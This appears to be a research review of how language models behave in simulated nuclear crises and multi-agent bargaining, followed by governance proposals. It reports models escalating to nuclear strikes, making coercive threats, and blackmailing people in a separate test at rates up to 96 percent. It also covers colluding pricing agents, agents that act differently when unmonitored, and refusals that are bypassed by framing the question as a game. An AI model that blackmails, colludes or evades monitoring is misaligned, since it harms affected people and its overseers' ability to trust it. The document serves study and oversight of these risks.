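Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games. Each model met each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher | Action matched announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72% |
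| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% |

(The win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.) At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both did in 95 percent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to the second figure. Payne also reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of games, but this counts every move scored at 450 or higher, including threats against cities, which score 850. By his count, models made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon only three times, so somebody used one in at least 17 games.

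All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times an accident had turned a lesser move into a full attack. Claude threatened cities in 64 percent of its games and never attacked them.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Payne calls the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a concession gives up territory and earns nothing in return.

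Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Its average move rose from 78 points without a deadline to 200 with one. It reached 450 points in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. On the last turn of the contest over minerals, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a tactical strike and won.

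The change in its win rate is less certain. If its six wins had been spread at random among its 12 games against other models, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of either winning or losing all four games without a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also had more extreme stakes, such as the overthrow of the government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

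### Did the models mean what they announced?

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

However, his measure counts any action within 50 points of the announcement as a match, and the rungs are much further apart near the top of the ladder. Sending in ground troops (70) after announcing sanctions (30) counts as a match, but carrying out a strike (450) after announcing a nuclear threat (350) does not. The figures may therefore overstate Claude's reliability at low levels of escalation.

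The paper also leaves it unclear whether a false announcement could mislead anyone about the move it accompanied. One passage describes announcements as a way to communicate within a turn, but according to another, the other side saw them only on the next turn, when it could also see the move. If the second description is right, a false announcement could affect a model's reputation but could not disguise the current move.

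A model's reputation influenced what its opponent expected. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly acted with more restraint than it had announced, and Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced several tactical nuclear strikes and chose them, but Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. An accident then turned the strikes into all-out war. GPT-5.2 had announced its choice accurately that turn, although Payne describes it as exploiting its reputation for restraint.

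### Threats to deter and threats to extract

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y" (241 by GPT-5.2 and 34 by Claude). The other side stepped down on the next turn after 27 percent of them. It is hard to tell from this whether the threats worked, because Payne doesn't report how often opponents stepped down without being threatened. He also gives no figure for how often the models carried out their threats, though he observes that GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its threats.

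Some threats were meant to deter an attack. Claude, for example, warned that it would respond overwhelmingly to any nuclear launch against its territory. Others were meant to force a concession, as when Gemini threatened to destroy the other side's cities unless it immediately stopped all operations. As in the 100-unit dispute, a threat should have to be more credible to force a concession than to deter an attack.

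A model that followed this logic would use threats to extract concessions only when it expected the other side to believe them. Payne's results don't show whether the models did this, because he did not count these threats separately from defensive ones. Telling them apart would be difficult because both countries claim the disputed territory, so each can describe its threats as defensive.

Models also make coercive threats outside war games. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) used a short version of a test in which a model can blackmail someone by email. The rate of blackmail and other coercion ranged from 0 percent for GPT-4o to 41.5 percent for the most coercive model. Describing the relationship between the model and people as one of trust reduced the highest rate to 19 percent. An earlier, multi-step version of the test produced blackmail rates of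 up to 96 percent.

### Do other tests find the same?

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice instead of having them play a whole crisis. The models included GPT-5.2 and some newer than Payne's, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 76 escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model, but nuclear use in less than 2 percent.

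*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found far higher rates in a different set-up. Nine models advised a country that had nuclear weapons and could destroy its opponent without any risk of retaliation. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win. When the prompt was in English, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch every time, even when its side was certain to win without one. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch 40 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. But when its side would otherwise lose, Opus recommended a launch 90 percent of the time.

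GPT-5.2 therefore looks restrained in one test and ruthless in another, while in Payne's games it can look either way depending on the scenario. The tests differ in whether the opponent can strike back, how the model can win, and whether it has alternatives that could succeed. None of the rates measures how likely the model is to recommend using nuclear weapons in general.

### Are the models only playing a part?

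Payne based his two leaders loosely on those of the early Cold War, and a model may continue the story as if it were writing a thriller. The prompt describes one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Gemini may have been following this description when it played that leader and wrote that unpredictability was one of its tools.

Payne replies that the models behaved very differently given the same descriptions, and that their habits persisted when they switched sides. This is good evidence that the descriptions alone did not determine the results. But models can also play the same role differently, so these differences don't show that the models would behave this way outside a fictional scenario.

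Models seem to treat a game differently from a direct question. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A model that recognises that nobody dies in a simulation has no reason to hold back. But armed forces that use models for planning will also describe hypothetical wars to them, and a refusal offers little protection if it disappears when someone calls the decision a game.

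Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects. Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 percent to zero when Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese. In another test, with an English prompt, the rate was 93 percent when he told the model to reason in English and 37 percent when he told it to reason in Japanese. The model mentioned the victims and the moral consequences more often when it reasoned in Japanese, although the prompt mentioned neither.

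In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, the average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. But the models often changed their advice even when the scenario stayed the same. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and got the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found similar instability in five older models that answered in their own words.

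These results make it hard to attribute a fixed level of aggression to any model. The danger remains, because prompts written in a real crisis may well mention a deadline or a threat to the country's survival.

There is little basis for claiming that current models are more warlike than people in the same position. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison. Human leaders escalate too, and people might have escalated just as far in Payne's game, where the higher move gains territory. The fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is weak evidence that people are more restrained, because, as Payne points out, the record covers few crises and may partly reflect luck. The 2024 comparison with experts found real differences, but it used much older models and did not involve nuclear weapons.

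### Advisers and decision-makers

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These promises don't prevent a model from drafting the options that a leader chooses from. A leader can reject bad advice, but one who asks the model only once may not realise how arbitrary its answer is. For 24 percent of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

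Advisers could ask a model the same question several times, with and without the deadline, and show the leader all the answers. This would expose unstable advice, but consistent advice can also be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

A model that makes the decisions itself is more dangerous because people may not notice a mistake before the other side responds. Accidents occurred in 18 of Payne's 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none did, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. A person with a veto could stop some of these moves, or call the other government to explain. But the veto may also make a threat less credible, as with the Soviet Perimeter system, so a government that relies on threats has some reason to give up the veto.

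## Does making AI systems better at cooperating make them safer?

The skills that help AI systems cooperate can also help them deceive, threaten and collude, so improving these skills could do harm as well as good.

One problem is that cooperation may harm outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues point out that societies forbid some kinds of cooperation for this reason, such as students sharing answers in an exam or a peer reviewer asking an author to pay for a good review.

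Developers cannot simply leave out coercive skills, because cooperation often depends on them. A contract works partly because each side accepts a punishment for breaking it, and the grim trigger strategy sustains cooperation only by punishing defection. Competition between groups may be one of the best ways to teach agents to cooperate within a group, but it would probably teach them coercion too.

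### Do the harms cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They argue that these gains add up, while gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, just as neither of two chess players gets much of an advantage if both take lessons. They also point to history, where larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rival ones.

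The chess comparison works for skills that only move money from one side to the other, but it works less well for commitment. Suppose A and B would split the 100 units equally if neither could commit to a demand. If only A can commit to demanding 60, it gains 10 at B's expense. If both can, they sometimes both demand 60 and fight, so each averages 45, as in the earlier equilibrium, which is 5 less than if neither could commit.

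Dafoe and colleagues accept that the argument is weaker for destructive abilities, but reply that deterrence often restrains their use, as with nuclear weapons. This is partly true in the example. If each side loses 40 in a fight instead of 20, they fight less often, but their average of 47.5 is still below 50.

The hypothesis also depends on the gains being widely shared. A buyer with a weak bargaining agent doesn't benefit when the seller has a better one, and drivers have no agent negotiating for them when petrol stations' pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high.

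### Which skills favour cooperation?

One answer to the dual-use problem is to work mainly on skills that help cooperation more than coercion. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Clifton and Sammy Martin call this differential progress. *Cooperative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the dangerous skills are already emerging outside the field, so researchers in the field should study them and promote their beneficial uses. This is a fair reply to the charge that the field creates the danger, but it assumes researchers can separate the good uses from the bad. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, treats whether they can as an open question.

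The ability to cooperate is hard to separate from the ability to coerce because both can involve conditional commitments. A conditional promise to cooperate solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an unconditional one is useless, but the threat "I will attack unless you pay" is also conditional. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments may favour cooperation if they take effect only when every party agrees, as contracts do. If A and B have 50 units each, B would not agree to let A commit to attacking unless B pays 15. But both would sign a contract to split the 100 units equally if each expected to average 45 from locking in demands.

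Consent is not a complete safeguard. If A can already make its threat credible in some other way, B may sign a contract to hand over the 15 units, because keeping 35 is better for B than a fight worth 30. Two petrol stations can also agree to keep prices high without the consent of the drivers who buy from them. A ban on one-sided commitments could also block useful ones. Some American states have each promised to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Each state binds itself separately, but together the promises work like a joint agreement.

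Verifying private information looks more promising. In the dispute over 100 units, for example, proof of A's strength can prevent a fight, though sometimes it only gives B a larger share. Reid and colleagues suggest letting agents certify a claim such as "sufficient funds", so a buyer could show that it can pay without revealing its account balance. Dafoe and colleagues mention tamper-proof recordings from self-driving cars, which could provide evidence after an accident.

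But A could also prove that it has bound itself to attack unless B pays, which would make the threat more effective. To favour cooperation, developers would have to make facts easier to verify than one-sided commitments. This is difficult if agents read each other's code, because the code may reveal both.

Persuasion is the weakest case for differential progress. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that skill at cheap talk may favour cooperation because listeners can ignore speakers who aren't worth hearing. But a listener has to know which speakers to ignore, and in the 2026 persuasion experiments false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Better persuasion would therefore help a fraudster about as much as an honest adviser. Tools that help listeners check claims would favour the honest adviser, so developers could work on those instead.

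### Changing what agents tend to do

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). Developers could therefore try to change how agents use their skills. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests creating agents that help strangers, return favours and care whether others achieve their goals. It also argues that cooperative AI systems should be better at joining forces to restrain power-seeking ones. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face also joined forces, so a general willingness to help other agents is not enough to make AI systems safe.

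Reducing spite is probably the safest change, because it gives an agent no new skill and often benefits its own principal. The two spiteful cars, for example, had no reason to accept a coin toss that both passengers would have preferred.

Adding concern for others is harder to get right. Suppose A plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with B and counts half of B's payoff as its own.

| | A's value from cooperating | A's value from defecting |
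|---|---|---|
| **B cooperates** | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| **B defects** | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, an AI agent A that gives some weight to agent B's payoff can end up defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, the reverse of what a sensible partner would do. If A gives B's payoff more than two thirds of the weight it gives its own, it always cooperates. A selfish B can then defect and get 5, while A's principal gets 0. In a repeated game, an agent that returns favours is safer, because it stops cooperating after the first defection.

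Language models may already be too trusting. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive adversary joined a debate among agents and reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. They also cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden adversary. Agents playing the adversary won 70 percent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

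Concern for third parties could prevent collusion. In the earlier example, the high price earns each petrol station an extra $300 a day and costs drivers $600. An agent that values each dollar the drivers lose at more than 50 cents of its own profit would prefer both stations to charge the low price. But an owner who wants only profit has no reason to choose this agent, because its objective would lead it to give up the extra $300 a day.

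### Can considerate agents survive competition?

An agent can lose out by showing restraint even when all agents would be better off if they all did so. Suppose four of the five agents at the lake try to catch 12 tons a month, while the fifth limits itself to 10. The lake is still empty after three months, as it would be if all five tried to catch 12. If the agents share the last fish in proportion to what each tries to catch, the restrained agent gets about 29 tons in total, compared with the 32 it would have got by fishing like the others.

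Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures among the risk factors for systems with many agents. If companies keep the agents that catch the most fish, those agents will replace the restrained ones. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint does not solve the problem and suggest quotas, prices or rationing that the shared environment enforces. With such enforcement, no agent can gain by taking more than its share, even if it is disposed to try.

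But considerate agents do not always lose. In the CoopEval experiments, cooperation became almost universal when users switched to the most successful models and the same players were likely to meet again. The rules of the market, as well as training, therefore affect whether a cooperative disposition survives.

### Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Several organisations have proposed such rules. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The memo calls for ways to identify agents, test them together, monitor them continuously, report incidents and reward responsible behaviour. The tests would look for conflict, collusion and adversarial influence.

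An agent that bargains well with its own copy may fail with an agent trained to a different standard of fairness, as the experiments on the coin game showed. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma but never in the last, so a test that hid the end of the game could have made it look more reliable than it was. Evaluators therefore need to vary the partners, what each side knows, and whether the agents expect to meet again.

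A company cannot do this alone because it cannot see how other companies have built their agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies enter their agents into a shared test environment. If no such environment exists, a company can build plausible partners or use copies of its own agent, but the results will be less reliable. In some runs, evaluators can also tell an agent that nobody is monitoring it and check whether its behaviour changes.

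Even good tests have limits. A company may update its agent afterwards, and a real opponent may use a tactic that no tester thought of. And even if a test reveals that two pricing agents collude, their owners may have no reason to stop them.

### Limits on commitments and human approval

Reid and colleagues suggest making commitments stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, would help agents make enforceable promises. Cancellation periods would let principals undo an expensive mistake. But if one side can cancel after the other has done its part, the other has only a bare promise to rely on. The cancellation period therefore has to end before either side does its part, or cancelling has to undo what both sides have done.

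Another option is to cap the deposit an agent can put at risk. A would lose 20 by carrying out its threat to attack B over the 15 units, so a deposit makes the threat credible only if A would lose more than 20 by backing down. A cap of 20 would rule out that deposit but still let A back any promise that it could gain less than 20 by breaking. The cap would not stop threats that an agent would lose little by carrying out, such as a threat to publish a secret, and an agent might still bind itself in other ways, for example by changing its own code.

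Requiring a person to approve irreversible or high-value deals would catch some errors that a spending limit misses. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation that takes several days, and it closes a deal above the new limit. If the agent had asked for confirmation before committing, the buyer could have refused.

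Human approval helps less when the principal wants exactly what the agent is demanding, as with the passengers who both want the motorway. It may also miss collusion, which can consist of many small, easily reversed price changes. Human review slows agents down. The possibility that a person will refuse also makes an agent's threats less credible, as with the nuclear veto, along with any promises that still need approval.

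### Identity and liability

Partners cannot rely on an agent's reputation if the agent can return under a new name or invent its own references. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. An agent with many identities could use some of them to praise another of its identities. A registry that links every agent to a verified principal would let others discount this praise, but verifying that each principal is a distinct person is hard on a large scale.

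Identifiers would not prevent collusion between petrol stations whose owners everybody already knows. They could also make some threats more effective, because an agent with a lasting identity can build a reputation for carrying out threats as well as for keeping promises.

The Foundation's memo suggests liability, insurance and purchasing standards. Liability would give known owners a reason to behave better, but the expected penalty has to exceed the gain to deter them. Suppose petrol stations gain $300 each per day by keeping prices high, and courts catch one in four cases. If each owner only has to repay the gain, the expected penalty is $75 per day, so the damages would have to exceed $1,200 for each day of high prices. Liability also adds little when two agents miss a deal that would have benefited only their own principals, because the principals already bear that loss.

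Courts also need evidence of what happened between the agents. Each company may have records of its own agent, but investigators may not be able to combine them into a single account. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log in which any later changes would be detectable. Each company would sign the record of its own agents' actions.

A marketplace could also look for prices that move together and automatically suspend the sellers involved, although a shared rise in costs would also make prices move together. Reid and colleagues also suggest monitoring agents' messages and written reasoning for signs of collusion, but warn against training agents to avoid detection, since this could lead them to collude in less visible ways.

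An article in AI Frontiers describes proposals informed by an August 2026 workshop. They include limiting agents' access to the financial system so that a rogue agent could not acquire large sums of money. The article also discusses legal personhood for AI systems, which would let people sue a system itself. These ideas partly conflict, because an agent would need money to pay damages and could use the same money to back up a threat.

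### What current rules cover

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), whose safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

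The code defines deception as model behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", including behaviour that evades oversight. This includes true statements that mislead, but it doesn't cover an agent that wears someone down without changing their beliefs. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an overview by the law firm BCLP, notes that the code's list of systemic risks is not exhaustive. A company could therefore also assess how its model bargains or makes threats.

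Companies that follow the code must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. These deadlines depend on the harm rather than on how the model caused it, so a company would have to report such an infrastructure disruption even if its agent caused it by carrying out a threat against another agent. A cartel or a failed negotiation fits these categories less easily.

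The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) addresses interactions between agents more directly. Its companion report on managing the risks of AI agents includes principles on traceable identity, multi-agent stability, the ability to interrupt agents, and human oversight.

Developers also have their own safety rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April 2026 version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. It has no separate risk category for commitment, threats or bargaining.

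Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Because the threshold is about misuse, it fits a propagandist using a powerful model better than an AI purchasing agent that starts manipulating suppliers on its own. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and describes research that measures both how well a model manipulates people and its propensity to do so, which matters more for the purchasing agent.

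If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it outside the company. It may consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available, since its own release would then add little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all release models with weaker safeguards than they would have chosen together. According to the framework, some safeguards protect society only if all relevant companies adopt them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes several of the April changes but criticises the company's reliance on its own judgement with limited external accountability.
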